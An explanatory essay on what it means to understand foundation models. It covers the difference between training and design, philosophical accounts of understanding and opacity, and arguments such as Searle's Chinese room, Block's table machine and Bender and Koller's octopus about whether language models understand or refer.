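# Understanding Foundation Models: What It Means to Understand a System That Was Trained and Not Designed

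## Two questions about understanding a trained model

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The most common kind is the large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and is used in chatbots, coding assistants and search engines. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" in a 2021 Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and serves as the base for other systems.

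A neural network is simple arithmetic on a huge scale. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed function to the next layer. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay the same for every user and question. The numbers the network computes from a particular input are called activations, and they change with the input. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The largest networks have trillions, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024).

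Anyone who has a model's weights can read every one of them and recompute every step between a question and its answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this position to that of a physicist who knew every particle in the universe and could move each atom at will. Yet the companies that make these models cannot say in general how a model reaches its answers. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this is because the company designs the rules of training and then has to investigate the behaviour that training produces. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's research on the subject, says of large language models, "Nobody really knows how they work internally."

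Some of the researchers best placed to understand trained models have lowered their aims. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. However, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. If this is right, individual neurons are easier to understand than most of the field had feared, though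 researchers still have to work out how they combine.

### What people write and what training produces

People write the training recipe, which has four ingredients: an architecture, which fixes how many layers there are and how they connect; a body of data; an objective, usually a number called the loss that measures how wrong the network's outputs are; and a rule for changing the weights so that the loss falls. The recipe can be short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* describes a complete one in 200 lines of ordinary Python, which include the data handling, a small network of the same type as GPT-2, the update rule and the loops that train and run the model. Karpathy thinks everything that a large company adds to this "is just efficiency". That slightly understates the work of choosing data and the later rounds of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. But it is right in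 the respect that matters here, since none of the 200 lines specifies anything about grammar, geography or how to add.

The update rule in its simplest form is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each weight, measuring how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign means that each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

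A network with a single weight θ illustrates the rule. Its output for an input x is θx, and the data consist of one example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. With squared error, the loss is L(θ) = (2θ − 6)², and its slope is 4(2θ − 6). If θ starts at 1 and η = 0.05, the network outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is then 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. A second step gives a weight of 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07, and with more steps the weight approaches 3.

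The network learned to triple its input, although nobody typed the number 3. The programmer still influenced the result by choosing the architecture. If the architecture had been x + θ, the same example and the same rule would have produced a network that adds 4. So the recipe limits what training can find, but the result isn't written in it.

With one weight, a person can look at the trained value and say what it does. But with just two weights in a row, the output is b × a × x, and training will settle on some pair whose product is 3, such as 1.5 and 2 or 6 and 0.5, depending on where the weights started. Someone who sees only the 1.5 can't tell that the model triples its input, because that depends on both weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Training adjusts them automatically, and as Buijsman and Durán point out, there are too many for anyone to watch the process directly or to read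 off afterwards which patterns the finished model uses.

The loss for a language model, like the squared error, is a simple formula. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is about 1.61. An update that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the loss to 1.39. Developers repeat such updates over an enormous amount of text. Whatever the model can do with French geography after training is a by-product of many small reductions in the loss.

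The author of an ordinary program chooses each of its rules. In Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. A programmer who wants an editor to supply the closing mark writes a rule that stores the opening mark and repeats it. If the editor gets it wrong, the programmer finds the faulty line and fixes it. A language model trained on code also closes its quotation marks correctly, but no line of code contains the rule. Researchers at OpenAI had to train special networks with few connections before they could isolate the parts that do this small task.

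The difference is easy to overstate. Some hand-written programs are also very hard to understand. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) discusses climate models, which grow over the years as teams add modules for clouds, oceans or sea ice and then connect them with code that has no theoretical motive except that the model fails without it. And anybody can understand the one-weight network above, which is a trained system. Hand-written programs still start with an advantage, because a person had a reason for each line that others can ask for or reconstruct, whereas the only recorded reason for a trained weight is that it lowered the loss.

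### Understanding by the model, understanding of the model

Discussions of "AI and understanding" easily shift between two questions. One is whether the model grasps its subject (understanding by the model), and the other is whether people grasp how the model works (understanding of the model).

How well people understand a model and how much the model itself understands are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The publisher of a Portuguese phrase book knows exactly how the book works, yet nobody thinks the book understands Portuguese. An interpreter understands Portuguese very well, though no neuroscientist can explain in any detail how the interpreter's brain does it. Likewise, showing that a language model's workings are obscure does not show that the model is clever, and finding simple arithmetic inside it does not show that it is stupid.

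The two questions have the same form. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by psychologists, a philosopher and computer scientists, treats every claim about understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T. In "Does the model understand Portuguese?" the model is S and the language is T. In "Do its engineers understand the model?" the engineers are S and the model is T. Any account of understanding can therefore apply to both questions.

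### What philosophers take understanding to be

Philosophers often start from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, because a person can see more or fewer of the connections, and knowing a list of separate facts is not enough. But "see" is a metaphor, and the main accounts of understanding differ in what they replace it with.

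James Woodward, a philosopher of science, instead treats understanding as the capacity to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Understanding in this sense covers possible cases as well as actual ones. For example, someone who understands the gears of a bicycle can say what would happen if the chain moved to a larger sprocket at the back, even on a bicycle they have never ridden.

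Related views treat understanding as a skill. Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so means having several abilities, such as following an explanation of it, giving that explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A pupil who can only recite the textbook lacks these abilities. Henk de Regt, who writes about the sciences, emphasizes the researcher's skill in using a theory. On his account, a physicist who finds a theory intelligible can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Both views apply quite naturally to people who study a language model. An engineer who has every weight on disk does not understand the model in either sense if they cannot say, even roughly, how its answer would change if the question changed.

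Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise his view, a person understands a set of observations by having an explanation that is shorter than the observations and would let the person reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, a thousand readings of a pendulum's position can be reduced to one equation and a starting position, whereas a thousand random digits cannot be compressed and contain nothing to understand. The obvious objection is that a zip file is shorter than the original document but does not help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this objection and conclude that only some compressions explain. Chen and colleagues read Wilkenfeld as setting requirements on both what a person has internally and what the person can do with it. This reading also answers the objection, since no reader can use a zip file as it stands.

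Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding is factive, meaning that the ideas that make it up have to be true. Those who deny this point out that frictionless planes help physics students understand real slopes, although no frictionless plane exists. Factivists reply that the students' insight comes from what the model gets right about gravity and angle, not from the false assumption that there is no friction. This dispute matters for the study of neural networks because any explanation of a trained model that is short enough for a person to hold in mind will leave out or distort something.

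### A look-up table and an equation

Chen and colleagues want people who make claims about machines to specify S, T and the account of understanding they are using. They do not choose an account themselves. S could be language models as a class, a particular trained version of GPT-4, or GPT-4 with access to the internet. It could also be GPT-4 with a person feeding it hints about how to reason, in which case the understanding may belong to the pair and to neither member alone. The target, T, could be word meanings, English syntax or what a speaker is trying to convey, and a system may do well on only one of these.

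They sort accounts of understanding into two main families. In model-based accounts, understanding consists in a system's internal representations and procedures, and perhaps a world model, which is a structure that mirrors the parts and relations of the thing it is about. In ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do. Either kind can add a requirement about history (the system must have acquired its representations or abilities through the right sort of contact with the thing understood) or about experience (understanding must feel like something to the system).

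Their test case compares two machines that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the entry for that time from a table of measured falls. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION gets answers wrong because its formula ignores air resistance. For a fall of two seconds it gives 19.6 metres, whereas the measured distance in the table might be slightly smaller.

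Two imaginary scientists agree on all of this and still disagree about which machine understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks the test score is at least part of what understanding is, and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score as only indirect evidence and picks EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time, while the table at best implies this relationship. More testing of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because they differ over whether a score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it.

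Model-based accounts support Dr Decode. Ability-based accounts can support either Dr Benchmark or Dr Decode, depending on which abilities they count. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP gives no answer if its table has entries only for whole seconds. An ability-based account therefore also favours EQUATION if it counts generalisation, which is correct performance on cases outside the stored or training data. Woodward's question favours EQUATION too, because predicting a fall on the Moon means changing only one number in EQUATION, while LOOK-UP would need measurements of falls made there. The 83% is partly a result of the examiner's choice of questions, which happened to be about times in the table.

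The verdict is more complicated if understanding also depends on a system's history. If the entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, then the table has a direct causal link to real objects falling through air, and one might grant that it understands how these objects fell on these occasions, though not that it understands gravity. The origin of EQUATION is not given, but a formula that works so well was presumably shaped by measurements at some point. Chen and colleagues show why history might matter with the example of an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another Alex, similar in every relevant way, would have left the system in exactly the same state, but the therapist has never met her. Many people would say that it understands the first Alex and not the second, even though the two cases differ only in their history.

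Requiring experience for understanding does not distinguish the two machines, since neither shows any sign of experience. There is also no agreed way to measure experience, and people's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether they understand. The requirement still has some appeal in other cases. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth but feel that they properly understand this only when they see a bowling ball beside a peppercorn.

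Both main families of accounts have a weakness. Accounts based only on internal structure overlook that a system could have the right structure and not use it. A student whose brain somehow encodes Newton's law, but who misapplies it in every exercise, does not seem to understand it. Accounts based only on performance face the problem that every test is finite. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, a tester still has to decide whether it understands falling objects or only falling objects in a vacuum, and the simplest way to decide is to read its formula. In practice, then, each family also relies on the kind of evidence the other uses. Combining the two is easy with EQUATION, because the formula fits on one line, but hard with a language model, for reasons that philosophers discuss under the heading of opacity.

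### Opacity

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that bear on whether and why the result is right. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so a calculation that is opaque to one person can be clear to another, or become clear to the same person later.

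Whether a language model is essentially opaque depends on what counts as a relevant element. If every multiplication counts, the model is opaque to human beings and will remain so. GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it produces, so a person doing one every second without sleeping would need about 5,500 years to get through a single token. Humphreys had earlier suggested that a computation would become transparent in principle if it were slowed down enough for a person to inspect each step. Creel replies that a process that takes longer than a lifetime to check is opaque in practice. Creel adds that even finishing the check would not be enough, because a person can follow each step and still not see how the steps together produce the result. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of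 water would produce a mountain of data with nothing in it marked "turbulence" or "temperature".

The relevant elements could instead be larger steps, the equivalents of temperature, such as an intermediate conclusion or a rule that the model applies. In that case, how opaque a model is depends on what researchers have found out so far, and they may find out more. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone can understand these models is about which of these two readings to adopt and whether the larger steps exist.

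Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowing the general rules a program follows to get from input to output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements those rules. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. It is possible to have one form without another. Cosmologists who knew which function they wanted to compute found coding errors only when they compared two standard software packages, and studying an algorithm will not reveal that a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in a telescope's memory.

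Creel notes that machine learning complicates transparency, because there are at least two procedures to be transparent about, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. For a language model, the scheme looks like this.

| Form of transparency | The training program | The trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: which procedure is it? | Yes. It takes gradient steps that lower a stated loss. | For the most part no. Nobody can state the general rules by which it arrives at an answer. |
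| Structural: how does the code carry it out? | Yes, for anyone who can read the code. | Every weight is legible, but its contribution to an answer usually is not. |
| Run: what happened this time? | In part. Developers can log each step, but no one can read all the data. | In part. Developers can record the prompt, the software and the activations. Outside users seldom can. |

The puzzle about the legible weights belongs in the right-hand column. Creel illustrates it with an image classifier. Someone who has the weights and the picture can trace every neuron's response and predict the final label, and still be unable to say why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed. In the bottom row, the public is at a greater disadvantage than the makers. Chen and colleagues observe that a product with a single name may send different questions to different underlying models,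 so a user may not even know which system answered.

Philosophers have questioned Humphreys's definition in several ways. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits a model when researchers have explained some of its behaviours but not others. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the machine and sometimes for the situation of the people around it. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to tracing all opacity to human limits, such as lack of skill or short lifespans, and argues that some of the opacity in machine learning has other sources. If Alvarado is right, better training for engineers will not remove all of it.

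Creel concludes that full transparency needs all three forms, but that a given task may need only one. A defendant who suspects that skewed arrest records have raised a computed risk score needs to know about the data and how the software used them, and a perfect account of the algorithm would not help. An engineer who must predict how a language model will answer questions unlike any that testers have tried needs functional transparency, which nobody yet has for the model as a whole.

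## Arguments about whether a trained model can understand

Some arguments about whether a model understands anything are based on the kind of system it is, or on what it had to learn from, and need no experiment. The most famous one is older than language models and was directed at ordinary computer programs.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person finds the matching shapes in the books, copies out the shapes the rules call for, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside has no idea what any of it means.

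Searle's conclusion covers every program. The person's case is meant to show that handling symbols by their form, however well, does not amount to knowing what they mean. A computer also handles symbols only by their form, so it does not understand Chinese merely because it runs the right program. Searle grants perfect performance from the start, so no test result can refute his argument. The argument also applies to a language model, whose rules came from training rather than from a programmer, because the model still only does arithmetic on numbers that stand for tokens.

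The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, books and notes, not the person alone. The person plays the part of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside one head, and still not know a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that such a person would have two separate sets of abilities, and would deny understanding Chinese when asked in English but claim to understand it when asked in Chinese.

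The systems reply blocks Searle's inference, since a whole can have properties that its parts lack, but it gives no reason to think that the whole understands. Both sides then rely on intuitions that come from picturing a patient clerk with some books. Working through GPT-3 by hand would take thousands of years per token. There seems to be little reason to trust anyone's sense of what it would be like to sit in the room for a process of that size.

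### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block made a narrower argument that has held up better. He argued that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is more than the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and he described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which everything one party says makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth. The machine will pass any one-hour test, yet Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because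 the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. Two systems could therefore behave identically in all circumstances and still differ in intelligence because they produce that behaviour in different ways.

One objection is that the intelligence of any machine would then belong to its builders. Block replies that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems would not merely repeat what somebody had already worked out. He compares the table machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them.

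The list would be finite but enormous. Suppose the judge types 20 words a minute for an hour, or 1,200 words, and that only ten words could come next at each point, which is far too few because the judge could type anything. The judge might then type any of 10^1,200 things, and the machine needs a reply ready for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even with one reply stored on every atom, the machine would run out after 80 words, or four minutes.

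Block accepts that nobody could build the machine, but he needs it only to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. For real networks, however, the table's size matters. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights takes up 16 bits, the model holds 2.8 trillion bits. A table of that size would be full after 12 of the judge's words, even if each reply took only one bit. A network a thousand times larger would have room for only three more. Yet GPT-3 gives fluent replies to prompts of many hundreds of words, so it must work out its answers by using the same weights for a vast number of different inputs.

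This shows that a language model is not Block's machine. It does not show that the model understands, because a program can produce replies without a complete table or anything like thought. Block mentions a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father" and answering with a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A large network could combine memorised passages with thousands of such tricks. Block's argument establishes that intelligence depends on how replies are produced. He thinks it requires a certain "richness" of processing, but he does not say what the richness consists in, so his argument does not identify what to look for inside a model.

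### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, claim that a system trained only on the form of language (marks, sounds or bytes) has no way to learn its meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that match each expression in E with the communicative intents in I that people can use it to convey. They define understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. The intent of "Open the window!" is about a real window, but the text contains only the words.

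Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A accepts this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear confronts A, who has only some sticks and begs for help, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

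The argument makes two claims that need separate assessment. The first follows almost directly from defining meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, since someone who has only the words has only one side of that relation. The second is a prediction that the octopus's behaviour will sooner or later expose it as an impostor. Bender and Koller argue that because people constantly find new things to talk about, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise, and the calculation about Block's table shows that real networks must be doing something other than memorising.

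When Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the prediction now looks wrong. This does not refute the argument as they stated it, because they limited it to systems trained on form alone. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data that state how sentences are related. Most current assistants were also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so the argument does not directly apply to them.

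Bender and Koller also point out that children do not learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and toddlers learn words best when an adult is attending to the same object. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it has less bearing on what a model can learn when trained on more text than any child could hear in many lifetimes.

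### What a learner can recover from assertions

In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. They think this is impossible because the text of a program does not show what happens when a computer runs it. Critics pointed out that programmers also write tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 right after a line that sets x to 3. Such a test puts some information about meaning in the text itself. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues turned this dispute into a mathematical question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021).

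They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, where the context is the text on either side. The learner may consult an oracle, which is an imaginary source of always correct answers. For any two expressions and any context in which both make sense, the oracle returns

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can find out from the oracle that 2+2 and 4 have the same value, but not what that value is. It uses the oracle's answers to turn each expression into a representation. A separate procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. If the procedure is always right, the learner has "emulated" the language's meaning.

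Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible for every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. They call such languages strongly transparent, and simple arithmetic is an example. The learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one that equals the expression according to the oracle. It then uses that string's position in the order as the expression's representation. The search stops at "4" for "2+2", "1+3" and "4", so all three get the same representation. The search always ends because it will reach the expression itself if it finds no match earlier.

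Without transparency, emulation can be impossible. The proof uses a family of small Python programs that compare a number n with a secret number M, which is fixed for each language and may be infinite. The function leq() returns True if n is less than M. To emulate the language, the learner has to know in which contexts leq() and True have the same value. Suppose it has asked about values of n up to 1,000, and the oracle has always answered that the two are equal. M could be infinite, in which case they are always equal, or it could be 1,001, in which case they differ once n reaches 1,001. The learner must stop asking at some point, and wherever it stops, two languages that differ for larger n will both fit all the answers.

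Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key because whoever has M can run every program in the language, but nobody can get M from assertions alone. The result is correct but depends heavily on requiring the learner to be perfect across infinitely many contexts. They note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find where the answers change by repeatedly halving the range. For n up to a million, this takes about 20 questions. A human learner with the same oracle would also fail the unlimited version, and nobody concludes from this that people can't understand Python.

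The assumptions are far from the conditions of real training, and some make the learner's task easier. The oracle never errs and answers any question the learner chooses, whereas ordinary training text includes falsehoods and seldom states that two expressions are equal. English is also not transparent. "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it, and the value of "that" may depend on where someone is pointing, which no text records. Merrill and colleagues expect these complications to make learning harder, though they prove nothing about natural languages. Their definition, however, makes the task harder than it should be, because it forbids even one mistake, and people make mistakes in languages they understand.

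Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained small networks to see how much of the theory holds in practice. The training text consisted of about 819 million statements that two logical formulas have the same value, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), where T and F stand for true and false. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to tell from its activations whether two new formulas were equal. For a network built like GPT-2, the classifier was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for an untrained network. When they altered the language so that a neighbouring expression could reverse the value of a symbol, accuracy fell to 79.9%. The network learned nothing useful unless the data included statements that a formula equals itself.

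These networks had under 90 million weights, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. The results do show that training a network only to predict text can produce representations that track sameness of meaning, and that dependence on context makes this harder but not impossible. However, even a perfect emulator represents only which expressions are equal. In the proof, it represents "4" by a position in a list of strings. Whether this is understanding depends on what understanding a language requires.

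### Three views of understanding a language

Bommasani and colleagues devote a section of their report to whether a trained model can understand. They separate the question of what it would take for a model to understand (metaphysics) from the question of how anyone could tell whether it does (epistemology).

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" describes three views of what understanding a language is. According to internalism, a system understands when language calls up the right internal representations or concepts. According to referentialism, it must be in a position to know what would make a sentence true, so that it could judge "The cat is on the mat" if shown the scene. According to pragmatism, a system understands if it is disposed to use language properly, by drawing suitable inferences and making suitable conversational moves, whatever is going on inside it. Block's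 table machine understands English if pragmatism is true, so anyone who finds the toaster comparison convincing has a reason to reject pragmatism in this form.

The report then asks what each view implies for self-supervised training, in which a model learns only which symbols tend to occur together. A model may learn that "The sandwich contains peanut" usually continues with "butter and jelly" and seemingly know nothing about sandwiches. For a pragmatist this is no problem in principle, provided the resulting behaviour is right. Internalism requires the model to learn a mapping from words to concepts, and referentialism requires one from words to things. Text alone might not contain enough information to learn either. But the symbols can also encode photographs, sound or sensor readings, and then what occurs together with "jelly" includes pictures of jelly. If the octopus's cable also carried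 video from the islands, the octopus might still have too little data to learn what a coconut is, but the barrier would be a practical one. A referentialist can ask how a picture of jelly relates to actual jelly, and the report answers that a similar question arises for people, who also know jelly through their senses.

The views also differ in how anyone could test for understanding. Testing looks easiest under pragmatism, where only behaviour counts, but when a system reaches the agreed score, researchers usually decide that the test was flawed. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the right set of behaviours may be hard to specify, or that people may have held one of the other views all along. If internalism or referentialism is correct, behavioural tests can mislead, because a crude system may pass by exploiting gaps in the test and a system with the right mapping may fail because of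 a prompt's wording. Researchers would then also have to examine the model's internals.

They conclude that scepticism about future models "may be premature", because they know of no decisive reason why such models could not understand language, though they also say it is not obvious that the models could. They leave consciousness aside, so they do not answer someone who thinks that understanding requires experience. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) goes further and sides with pragmatism, arguing that the other two views are too poorly defined to apply rigorously. This is a fair complaint about internalism, which means little until somebody specifies which representations are the right ones.

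### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Bender and Koller's argument treats meaning as a link between words and the world. In a 2022 paper, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead apply the philosopher Gilbert Harman's conceptual role semantics to language models, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In this theory, a word's meaning is its role among other concepts. "Aunt", for example, gets its meaning from its connections with "sister", "parent" and "niece". Text is full of such connections, so a model trained only on text could learn a great deal of meaning. Even the emulator that has only the information about which expressions are equal would have learned part of it.

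The classic difficulty for this theory is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has the chemical formula XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets connected "water" with rain, thirst and the sea in exactly the same way, yet they were talking about different substances. So a word's role does not settle what it refers to. A defender can answer that role is enough for understanding and that reference is a separate question, since nobody would say that people on one planet understood the word better than people on the other.

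*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) accepts that meaning needs reference but rejects the argument from form. It compares ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a student called Luke, who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' pattern means nothing, while Luke's message says something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke refers to Peano even though the only sentence he has ever read about him was wrong. His word is connected to the man by the history of the name, passed from speaker to speaker, and not by anything Luke knows. Similarly, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

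A model's training text has this kind of history too, because people wrote "Peano" in it to talk about Peano, whether or not the model has any access to that fact. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the question is whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers who use the name. They lean towards including models, because models use language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. Even if a model's words do refer, the model might understand very little, just as Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

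Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a language model's words could mean something even if the model had no beliefs or intentions. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no mind. They call this derivative meaning, because it depends on the original author's. New sentences can have it too. A simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. In their view, a language model can do this on a much larger scale, because it takes its words from human text and preserves whatever makes that text intelligible.

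Lederman and Mahowald raise their own challenge to this picture, using invented names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a new name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited this reference from the training text. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald count this as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions if interpretationism is true. Interpretationism is the view that a system has such states whenever they explain its behaviour well enough. But this view has trouble with Block's machine, whose replies are also easiest to predict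 by treating it as Aunt Bertha. Lederman and Mahowald also remain open to the possibility that models lack semantic understanding altogether.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a later stage of training connects a model's words to the world. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise their view, reference requires both a history of contact between word and thing and a standard by which the model's use of the word can be right or wrong about the world. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can supply this standard, because people rate the model's answers partly for truth, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this stage also produce text that seems meaningful. The objection works only if that text is as meaningful as it seems, which Coelho Mollo and Millière could deny. Their proposal does identify a real difference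 between the stages, since the first rewards the most likely next word even when it makes a statement false, though human raters can also prefer an answer that only sounds true.

### Whether anyone needs the word

Some writers think it is a mistake to ask whether a model understands. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) calls them deflationists and includes Murray Shanahan, Luciano Floridi, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna among them. Deflationists recommend describing language models in mathematical or statistical terms and avoiding words such as "understands". Shanahan warns that these words bring in assumptions about people that may not hold for a system that predicts text, and Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence.

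Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday descriptions of chatbots, such as that they answer questions and make suggestions, and argue that these are literally true. They reason that answering a question normally involves knowing something, that knowing involves believing, and so on, until the model has a full set of mental states, including understanding. They also reject the inference from "it is just predicting the next word" to "it does not think", since a description of the low-level process leaves open what else the system is doing. The argument is weakest where it relies on these normal connections. In people, answering goes with knowing, but Block's machine also answers questions, at least as far as anyone outside can tell. Whether the connections hold in a language model is part of the dispute.

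Queloz and Beckmann argue that practical decisions force everyone, including deflationists, to use the concept of understanding. Their example is a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and receives an unexpected diagnosis. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help, since it does that whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. The doctor could look at the model's score on medical tests, but two models may both score 95% in different ways, one of them by picking up on superficial cues. The model's record on similar patients would be better evidence, but which patients count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which the doctor is trying to find out.

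So the doctor needs to know something about how the model reached this answer, such as whether the answer depends on the causes of the disease, whether it would stay the same if the question were reworded, and whether it fits with what the model says about treatment. Philosophers have used each of these as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a deflationist who asks such questions has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name. They then propose a definition for AI, in which a model understands what it is doing when internal machinery that mirrors the relevant parts of the subject controls its answer.

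The argument works against anyone who thinks "it's just statistics" answers the doctor, but it is less clear that the doctor needs the concept of understanding. Sometimes a doctor can check the diagnosis directly with a blood test, just as a mathematician can check a proof without considering who or what produced it. When there is no such check, reliability together with a causal explanation may be enough. An engineer can trust the falling-body machine EQUATION for a time that nobody has measured because its formula is accurate when air resistance is small. The engineer has a record of success and a reason to expect it to continue, without having made any claim about understanding.

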